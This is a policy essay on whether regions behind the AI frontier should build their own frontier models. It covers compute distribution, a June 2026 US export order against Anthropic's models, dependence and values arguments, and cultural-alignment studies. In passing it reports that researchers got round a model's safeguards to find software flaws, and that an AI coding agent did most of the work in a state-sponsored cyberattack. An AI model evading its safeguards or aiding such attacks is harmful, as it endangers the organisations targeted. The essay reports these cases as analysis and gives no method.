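# Should a region behind the frontier build its own frontier AI models?

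## What it means to be behind the frontier, and what building your own could mean

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write, translate, program, analyse data and operate a computer. As of December 2026, a few companies in the United States and China make all of them. Everyone else buys access, downloads whatever the companies choose to release, or goes without.

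The governments of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India are among those now deciding whether to pay for their own AI models. Writers on the subject often call these places middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or market size to influence how people use AI. Advocates of building mainly argue that no foreign government or company could withdraw a home-built model, that it would carry the region's own values, and that owning it would earn the region a say in the rules for AI. Much of this debate is about "sovereign AI", which is AI that a state or region can build, run or govern without another state's permission, though people use the term for anything from a trillion-parameter model to a room of imported chips.

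### How developers make a frontier model

To build a model, developers first collect text, images and audio from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that the model can learn from. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in its neural network. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the electricity demand of a 100,000-chip cluster, the usual size for frontier work this year, at roughly 130 to 180 megawatts.

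Pre-training produces a base model that contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, and post-training makes it easier to use. The developer trains the model further on selected examples, then rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, judging them by people's ratings or, in mathematics and programming, by whether they are correct. This stage needs less computing than pre-training and much more human labour, though artificially generated data has begun to replace some of that labour. During post-training, the developer also makes many of its choices about how the model should behave.

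Last, the developer connects the model to filters, search tools and an interface, and runs it for users. Running the model, called inference, uses chips and power for every answer. Inference has become a bigger part of the bill because many recent gains come from letting a model calculate for longer before it replies. A region could therefore train a good model and still lack the chips to run it for its own population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the whole process, from scratch, costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

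One company may pre-train a model, a second adapt it and a third run it, so a region can own just part of the process.

### Who is at the frontier, and who has the chips

In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are some months behind, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify them. In April 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models came from the United States and China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

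Compute is distributed nearly as unevenly. The word refers to the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and to the amount of calculation they do. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data by an American research group, uses customs records to trace where the chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) gives the same shares for those two countries, along with 5.1% for the 27 members of the European Union, 1.6% for Japan, 1.2% for the United Kingdom and 0.4% for South Korea. The gap is growing. The United States took 78% of the compute that came into use in the first half of 2026, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data.

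These percentages depend a good deal on what one counts. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Woodward and Rogoyski use a figure of about 90% for the United States and China together, while Epoch's shares add up to 82%. The difference may arise because their figure measures control of the compute behind frontier systems, while Epoch's measures where all AI chips end up.

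An AI supercomputer's location is a poor guide to who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers in any country can use many of these machines remotely through cloud services. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, so they presumably own some of the 5.1% in Europe.

Europe's share is small, but not obviously too small to train a frontier model. According to the tracker, the EU has 3,100 "H100-equivalents" (a unit based on a standard Nvidia chip of 2022) per million people, or about 1.4 million for its population of 450 million. A cluster of 100,000 current chips amounts to perhaps 250,000 H100-equivalents, so the EU already has enough for several such clusters. But its chips are spread across many data centres and owners, and are already in use. Even worldwide, the top laboratories use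 only a minority of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A European entrant would have to gather chips in one place and pay for them.

No country owns the supply chain behind AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), and it needs lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in it, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, and Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither having companies in the chain nor hosting parts of it gives a government control by itself.

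### Where the line falls: France and Canada

From here on, a region is "behind the frontier" if it hosts no developer of frontier models. This definition is hard to apply to Paris and Toronto, because their main developers, Mistral and Cohere, may or may not count as frontier developers.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) takes its test for frontier developers from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on AI safety that defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A jurisdiction counts as hosting no frontier developer if, by outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model at that scale by 30 July 2026. The sample is wider than the usual list of middle powers, ranging from Kenya and Peru to Japan, Germany and the EU itself. Each jurisdiction in it must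 govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

France and Canada are hard to classify. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both countries below the line on estimated compute.

Mistral has released a much larger model since their cut-off date, so France is worth checking again. Mistral Large 4 has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any given piece of text. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 4,000 of them running at full speed for 60 days would do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training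 runs usually get less than half of full speed, which suggests something like 2 × 10²⁵, or double that if Mistral used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Another way of estimating the training compute gives the same result. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Mistral would have needed some 340 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and developers of large models typically report tens of trillions. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three weeks of extra training before the weights came out in late October. Even with that training, France is still below 10²⁶, probably by a factor of two to five.

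Large 4 is very likely above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, though, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. European law would therefore probably treat Large 4 as potentially dangerous, even though it would not count as a frontier model in California.

A fixed number of operations is also only a rough measure of capability. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A developer could therefore use more than 10²⁶ operations in 2028 and still be well behind, or match an older frontier model with far fewer. A better test is how a developer's best model compares with the best that exists. France does not pass that test either. Mistral's stated aim for Large 4 was to get back towards the *open-weight* frontier, which trails the best closed models.

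Still, France is in a different position from most of the sample. It can regulate and tax a company that trains large models, and it has people who know how to train them. The United Kingdom has the people but not the company, because Alphabet, Google's American parent, owns DeepMind, which began in London. France would be deciding whether to make an existing developer several times bigger, while Peru would have to start from nothing.

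### Six meanings of "our own model"

Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that sovereignty over AI is a matter of degree and spans data, compute, models and norms. That seems right, but a finance ministry needs a more specific goal to budget for. In practice, a government that wants "its own" AI could mean any of six things.

| What the region does | What it controls | What it still imports |
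|---|---|---|
| Matches the best models | Training, weights, behaviour, release dates, other countries' access | Chips and much of the equipment behind them |
| Follows some months behind | The same, for a weaker model | Chips, many of the methods, and the newest capabilities until it catches up |
| Keeps a weaker fallback | A model and enough machines for essential services | Chips, and the better foreign models it uses on ordinary days |
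| Adapts foreign open-weight models | Its copy of the weights, further training, local language and data | Chips, the pre-trained model, and every later generation of it |
| Runs foreign models on domestic machines | The site, the data that passes through, who may use it | Chips, the whole model and, if the model is closed, permission to keep using it |
| Bets on a different kind of AI | The method and a head start, if the bet pays off | Chips, and today's models in the meantime |

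Chips appear in every row, and they would appear in an American table too, because American companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make them. No country meets the standard of importing nothing, so a region that insists on it is asking for more than any country has achieved.

Mistral is one example of a developer following behind the frontier. It pre-trained its model itself on Nvidia processors in its own European data centres, and it advertises the model to customers who want to host one on their own machines.

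Building a fallback is a more modest goal than following the frontier, though people often confuse the two. A follower has to keep spending to avoid falling further behind, while a region that wants a fallback only needs a model good enough to keep hospitals, ministries and power grids working if foreign models become unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski put Japan in the fallback group because it pays for selected domestic models and compute while staying inside global supply chains. They think a fallback model would handle much of routine cyber defence, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, but would leave defenders exposed to attackers with better models.

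Adapting an open-weight model is the cheap option, and it is what most countries with an AI programme do. It costs an estimated single-digit millions of dollars per model. A state that has downloaded the weights can keep them whatever the developer later decides, but it cannot make the developer release the next version. The weights also offer little security unless the state has the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more chips for its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

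If a region runs a foreign model with open weights on its own computers, no one abroad can switch it off. Running a closed model at home under licence may keep the data in the country, but the right to use the model still depends on a foreign company and its government. National data centres do not remove this dependence on their own. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually American, and concluded that such data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

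The bet on a different kind of AI is the hardest to assess. Nearly all leading models use one design, the transformer, and improve with more compute, so a region short of compute has reason to hope for another approach. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks, largely because its data was carefully selected. This is some encouragement, but the comparison covers only those benchmarks, and OLMo is still a refinement of the usual approach. Ideas in this field also spread quickly, so a real breakthrough might not stay in the region for long, and the companies with the most chips would be well placed to use it.

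Could a region simply spend its way up the table? Singh and Sengupta offer a small mathematical model of this. They write a country's control over models as

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

where x is spending on models, a is how much capacity each unit of money delivers, D and C are the country's capacities in data and compute on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly those two reinforce each other. The last term captures something real: money for models goes further in a country that has both data and chips, and the bonus vanishes if either is missing. But the authors chose this form and did not estimate it from evidence, and it has an odd consequence. With no data and no compute at all, a country could still get as close as it liked to full control just by raising x. That cannot be true of training a frontier model.

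Many disputes about sovereign AI are between people who have different rows of the table in mind. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability, but in the same article they urge governments to buy domestic inference and keep open-weight fallbacks. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) makes "the case for 'sovereign AI' strategies", yet it calls dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable. It recommends that middle powers specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with each other or spread their risks across suppliers. A government could follow any of that advice without training a frontier model. Whether Europe should have a fallback is therefore a separate question from whether it should build,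 or can afford, a laboratory that matches OpenAI.

A region that intends to enter at or near the frontier needs to know whether entry would give it what it wants, such as access that nobody can withdraw, a model that reflects its values, or a say in the rules. It also needs to know how entry would affect everyone else, because a new laboratory is a new competitor, and competitors may cut safety work to keep up with each other. A European laboratory, for example, might secure Europe's access but also make the race more dangerous. A ministry that runs a downloaded model in its own data centre may get much of the same security without adding a competitor at the frontier.

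## The argument from dependence: foreign models can be withdrawn

The most common reason for building a model at home is that someone abroad could take a foreign one away. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Frontier models are becoming an essential input to the economy and to cyber defence.
2. The country that produces them can cut off other countries' access.
3. It might do so even when this harms an ally.
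4. No supplier outside that country's control has a model that is good enough.
5. So the region needs a frontier model of its own.

In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026) gives a version of this argument and writes that its critics, Leicht included, dispute its premises but not its logic. But the logic has a gap, because the conclusion follows only if the producing country could not also stop the region's own model. The United States might be able to stop a model that needs American chips.

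### How much depends on having the best model

The case that frontier models are becoming essential is strongest in cyber security, because attackers already use them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that the agent had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public model completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. Woodward and Rogoyski, who collect this evidence, argue that a country whose defenders lack comparable tools will fall behind its attackers.

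They think, though, that a state short of money would almost certainly get more protection per pound today by fixing unpatched software, default passwords and similar lapses than by training a model. Most successful break-ins still exploit those lapses.

The economic half of the premise has less support. Woodward and Rogoyski expect firms without the best models to lose productivity to foreign competitors, which is plausible, but they have no measurements of it. The harm depends largely on whether users need the best model or just a good one. If a hospital can do its work with last year's model, losing this year's is a nuisance. Leicht's version relies on a much stronger claim, that being first gives a country a decisive economic and military advantage. That is a forecast, and Leicht presents it as an assumption. A government could reasonably insure against that outcome without being sure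 that the forecast is true.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The evidence that a government can cut off access is much firmer, because the United States has done it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

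Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. The order therefore covered a bank in Frankfurt, a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle and many of Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American users.

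Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had deployed one of them to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, because the order bound the developer and the platforms could do nothing about it. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. The United Kingdom got no exception, although its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

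The order did limited damage because Anthropic's older models remained available and few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm.

The two sides gave different accounts of the reason for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Officials thought that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing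 how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, but if it is right, an ally could not have predicted the order from how dangerous the model was.

Lawyers doubted that Lutnick had the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two grounds he cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation is an odd fit for a ban on all foreigners.

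It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable 5's users receive answers but never see the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to let it regulate such use was pending in Congress. Officials could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers (distillation). The Harvard essay finds this argument weak because the rules do not count showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from the program to its source code.

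An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none needed to (S&P Global, 2026). These doubts about the order didn't help anyone who had lost the models, because Anthropic complied the evening it was issued and lawsuits take longer than the eighteen days that the controls lasted.

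Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June, he allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described those organisations as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, though Anthropic was still working with officials that day to get Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

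Confidence was slower to return. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) concluded that customers had learned not to rely on American frontier models for anything essential without a fallback.

### Who gets the newest models first

Even before June, foreign users were waiting longer than some Americans for access. In early April, Anthropic announced an earlier Mythos model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it only to selected companies so they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes officials in allied capitals reading the list of partners and finding only US corporations. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that Anthropic then told the US government it wanted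 to admit more organisations, and Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, a handful of American firms had a two-month head start.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed a similar course. On 26 June, the company released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this limited release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about twenty customers. The company planned a general release within weeks and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

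A region that relies on American models now depends on decisions by US officials as well as by the companies. In April, a company chose its own partners, for a reason that most security experts would recognise. By the end of June, the US government was approving customers for two companies. An executive order of 2 June also provided for the government to see frontier models up to 30 days before the public does.

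### Did the United States discriminate against its allies?

Leicht does not think that the Fable case shows this, and called it "a red herring" in an interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit. No market had Fable 5 at the time, so Britain was no worse off than America. Leicht cares about access parity, which means that a region gets the same models as the American market at the same time. A shutdown for everyone does not breach it, but Washington would breach it by letting American firms have a model while refusing it to foreign ones. Leicht thinks that serious security fears would rarely lead Washington to do this, because if a model were too dangerous for Britain, it would make little sense to let every firm in America buy it unchecked.

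This described events fairly when they recorded the interview, on 19 June according to Reed. A week later, American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 and foreign ones had not. Even on 19 June, it described only the effects of the order. Lutnick had ordered what Leicht thought unlikely, a ban on foreigners for security reasons that let Americans keep their access. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell American customers from foreign ones.

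Leicht argues more convincingly in *The Moonshot* that the administration wanted the model off the market for domestic reasons and used export controls because they were the quickest tool available, with hardly a thought for allies. The exemption of 26 June partly fits this account, since it covered foreign employees of the approved organisations. But the motive remains uncertain, because Reed mentioned a report in *Wired* that the order was prompted in part by Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials linked to China.

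For a region deciding whether to rely on American models, the motive matters less than the use of export controls, which apply to foreigners by design. Leicht also expects developers to check their customers' identities more strictly, which would let them carry out the next order as written. American customers' complaints presumably helped get the June order reversed. If only foreigners had lost access, they would have had fewer allies in Washington.

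The US government had also sorted model users by country before June. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and divided the world into three tiers. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment and put several other allies in the middle tier. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

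American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have a strong reason to resist all this. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June order is a single case and might prove an aberration, but they think governments tend to reuse a tool once they have seen it work. That seems the safer assumption, because even a small chance of another order, at a time when much more depends on the models, is enough to justify some insurance.

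### Whether other suppliers are good enough

Competitors quickly tried to take advantage. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Lawfare reported that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

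Models like these are probably good enough for most office work, programming and public services, but the gap is larger in demanding security work. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes tried Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of last July, on a simulated company network. It completed the exercise once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. This somewhat overstates the closed models' advantage for ordinary customers, who cannot turn off safeguards as the testers did. Still, a country cannot yet get the best available defence from a downloaded model.

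Most of the good alternatives are Chinese, so a region that relies on them has swapped one foreign supplier for another. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing the next generation of models. Washington could also restrict access. In July, it was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models, and 179 founders and companies wrote to oppose them. Such limits could cut off European users who reach Chinese models through American cloud services. This is one reason Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to store their fallback models in their own countries.

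Some outside suppliers are therefore good enough for most uses today, but none is good enough for some of the most important ones.

### What a home-built model would cure

People who worry about dependence usually fear a sudden cut-off, a lasting delay before each new model arrives, or a threat to withhold access to win something else. A domestic model would affect each of these dangers differently.

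A model built in the region would protect it well against a sudden cut-off. Chips already in a European data centre keep running after an export ban, and so does a model whose weights are stored there. But a foreign open-weight model downloaded a year earlier would also keep running. Either model has to be in place when the order comes. Mistral took about two months to train Large 4, while the June controls lasted eighteen days.

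A **lasting delay** is much harder to remedy. Suppose the United States holds each new model back from foreigners for D months, and the region's own developer is L months behind the frontier. The home-built model is better than the newest American model on sale in the region only if L is smaller than D. The American firms' head start with Mythos was about two months, and even the Chinese developers are further behind than that, so only a developer at or very near the frontier would have helped. If the delay grew to a year or more, a developer further behind would start to be useful, although Leicht doubts that it could keep up with models it was not allowed to see.

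The delay might also take the form of a weaker product or rationing. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) warns that different countries could end up with different versions of the same American system. Every answer from a frontier model also uses scarce chips, and Leicht suggests in *Cut Off* that Washington could give American firms priority access to them. To run its own model, a region would have to buy chips in the same tight market.

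A country that supplies AI models can use the threat of withdrawing them as a **bargaining threat** without ever cutting off access. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. According to Leicht, American negotiators brought up food safety standards in talks over a technology agreement with Britain last December. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, even though the two were allies. A home-built model would weaken such threats to the extent that the region could manage without American models.

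Galileo is too encouraging a precedent for AI, because an AI developer must keep buying new chips to stay at the frontier. Leicht guesses that a serious attempt would need about 3 million of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips over four years. At roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that is more than five times all the AI compute now in the European Union. Nvidia is an American company, and a US government willing to restrict a model would have little trouble restricting the chips for a project meant to reproduce it. Leicht expects it would at least consider doing so. Nvidia would lobby hard against a ban and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does, but an industrial policy that depended on that lobbying would be risky.

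A regional project to build frontier models would also depend on American models, at least at first. AI agents now do much of the programming in the leading laboratories. A newcomer would have to rent them from its future competitors, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

Depending on foreign chips instead of foreign models would still make the region somewhat safer. The June order took effect within hours, whereas a chip embargo would take months or years to have a serious effect, as existing machines wore out and better models appeared elsewhere. That would leave time to negotiate or find substitutes, but the region would still need American permission to stay at the frontier.

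### Why Woodward and Rogoyski advise against matching the frontier

Woodward and Rogoyski accept nearly all of the premises but reject the conclusion. They think a government can end access by administrative order at any time, without notice and usually without a contractual remedy. But they find that only a handful of states could become fully self-sufficient. The hardware and energy cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that paid for one competitive model would face a far larger bill for the next. Power connections take years to get, experienced researchers are scarce, and much of the leading laboratories' expertise can't be bought.

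Britain is their main example. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of its public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain is paying for machines to run models, people to test them and some national models, but the government does not claim in its official documents that this will put the country at the frontier.

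Besides the fallback, they recommend that a government keep at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different jurisdictions. It should also ask for notice periods in contracts, rehearse switching models, and negotiate guaranteed access with the producing state. The European Commission has begun to move in that direction with its July action plan, which seeks structured ways to get secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

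A month before the directive, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed an option between a fallback and a frontier laboratory. It calls this AI latency, after countries such as Japan that have no nuclear weapons but could make them fairly quickly. Europe would keep the engineers, data and computers needed to produce a good-enough model in a crisis, and would agree beforehand on what counts as one. The analogy is limited because a country with latent nuclear capability expects months of rising tension in which to act, whereas Anthropic had about 90 minutes. Latency would help in a long embargo, but Europe would have to rely on a downloaded model for the first weeks.

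Woodward and Rogoyski's evidence is mostly about what individual states are doing now. It shows that none of them is on course to reach the frontier, which doesn't rule out a group of them getting there together. Leicht agrees that no single country could do it, but thinks that the EU, Canada and Australia together might deploy a frontier model within about two years of starting, if their governments were willing to fund it and the United States kept selling them chips.

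## The argument from values: would a home-built model carry the region's values?

A region might want its own model because it dislikes how foreign ones answer, even if its access to them were secure. The economist Diane Coyle made this case for Europe in *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* (Social Europe, 2025). She wrote that American models increasingly project a "US-centric worldview" that is diverging from Europe's, and proposed a publicly funded "Airbus for AI".

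The argument has four premises: AI models express values, those values come from whoever makes the models, foreign models express values that the region rejects, and a model trained at home would express the region's own. The last premise matters most to a finance ministry, because a region could dislike every foreign model and still fail to build one it liked better.

### Four things that people call values

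Sometimes "values" just means knowledge of a language and its culture. A Thai user may want a model that writes natural Thai and knows which parts of the body Thai etiquette treats as sacred.

A model's political and historical viewpoint is a separate issue from its language skill. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces some of South Korea's interest in home-built models to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which described the Dokdo islands as disputed between South Korea and Japan. South Korea controls the islands, and its government denies that there is any dispute. The objection was to the content of the answer, so better Korean would not have resolved it.

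Other people mean legal norms, above all privacy. Privacy depends mostly on where a company keeps data and which laws it must obey, so a region can protect it without training a model. South Korea's data protection authority, for example, investigated the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad without the required safeguards. Singh and Sengupta point out that storing data locally is not enough if a foreign company still manages it, so a strict government would want to control the machines too. But a foreign open-weight model running on those machines can meet the same privacy rules as a domestic one.

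Finally, values include safety priorities, that is, how readily a model helps with something dangerous and how careful its developer is before release. The proposals for a "CERN for AI", a shared European public laboratory, promise "trustworthy" AI partly in this sense.

### How far a model's views follow its maker's country

The classic evidence that a model's maker influences its values comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages, without asking for an opinion. Each model then rated, in a fresh conversation, how favourable its description was. The largest difference accounted for 55% of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism.

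Chinese models answering in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders, while American models answering in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Both the language of the question and the home of the developer affected the ratings. But American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. One weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could score equally warm descriptions differently.

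Newer work suggests that a model's nationality is a poor guide to its values. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models from the United States, China, France and Russia 224 short dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. One set measured how secular a model's choices were, and the other measured how "emancipative" they were, meaning how far they favoured autonomy, equality and speaking up over obedience. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both scales in every role the researchers tested. Two other American models, GPT-5 and Sonar Pro, were always in the bottom quarter on the emancipative scale, and most of the Russian models scored between them and Claude. Claude's average score was much closer to that of a French model, Mistral Medium 3.1, than to GPT-5's.

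The same model could also choose quite differently depending on its role. Across all 20, models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when acting for a user. A government that checked a model's opinions in conversation could be surprised by how it acts as an agent. Didenko and colleagues did not put the dilemmas to people, so their results cannot show which model suits which country.

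*Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 16 languages and 14 topics, reports that what a model treats as politically neutral changes with the language of the question, but that no language consistently leans one way. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), models in nearly every language give mostly secular answers that favour self-expression, while people within each country vary widely. Hindi is a partial exception, because some models give more traditional answers in it.

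An American model need not have American values. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that GPT-4's answers to a standard questionnaire fitted Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. That result may be due as much to the questionnaire as to GPT-4, since models often answer differently when they can write freely. Still, a region that rejects "American values" in AI should say which American model it means, because it might find another one acceptable.

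### Do local models answer more like local people?

Few researchers have tested this directly. The best attempt so far is by Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, who recruited 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in two values questionnaires and then answered questions about situations they considered realistic and important in their own culture. The researchers compared the participants' answers with those of leading American and Chinese models, five models that developers in Japan, South Korea and Singapore had built or adapted for their regions, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the researchers had trained on cultural data from each country.

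All the models fell well short of random groups of participants from the country in question, though the comparison puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage because those groups came from the same people who defined the target. Instructing the models, including the regional ones, to answer from the perspective of a culture such as Korea's brought them closer on the main questionnaire. If home training had instilled the population's values, the regional models probably would not have needed the instruction.

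Local models do better on knowledge, but they don't always beat a stronger foreign model. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 to 227 questions per language, taken from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources.

| Questions about | Local or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
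| China | Qwen2-72B | 85% | 82% |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95% | 98% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 72% | 88% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 46% | 73% |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61% | 95% |

The Thai and Nordic models are far smaller than GPT-4o, so the table partly compares large models with small ones. But each also scored about a point below Meta's Llama3-8B, the American model it was adapted from. The Korean results are more encouraging. HyperClovaX beat the large French and Chinese models on Korean questions by at least 14 points, and EXAONE, a small Korean model, beat all the foreign models of its size.

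Fifteen native speakers also graded longer answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated HyperClovaX a better cultural fit than GPT-4o for continuing a Korean novel (4.7 against 4.3 out of 5), but a worse one for answering questions about Korean customs (4.3 against 4.8). With so few graders, differences this small mean little. All these models are now old, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern that local training helps with local knowledge but general capability can help more.

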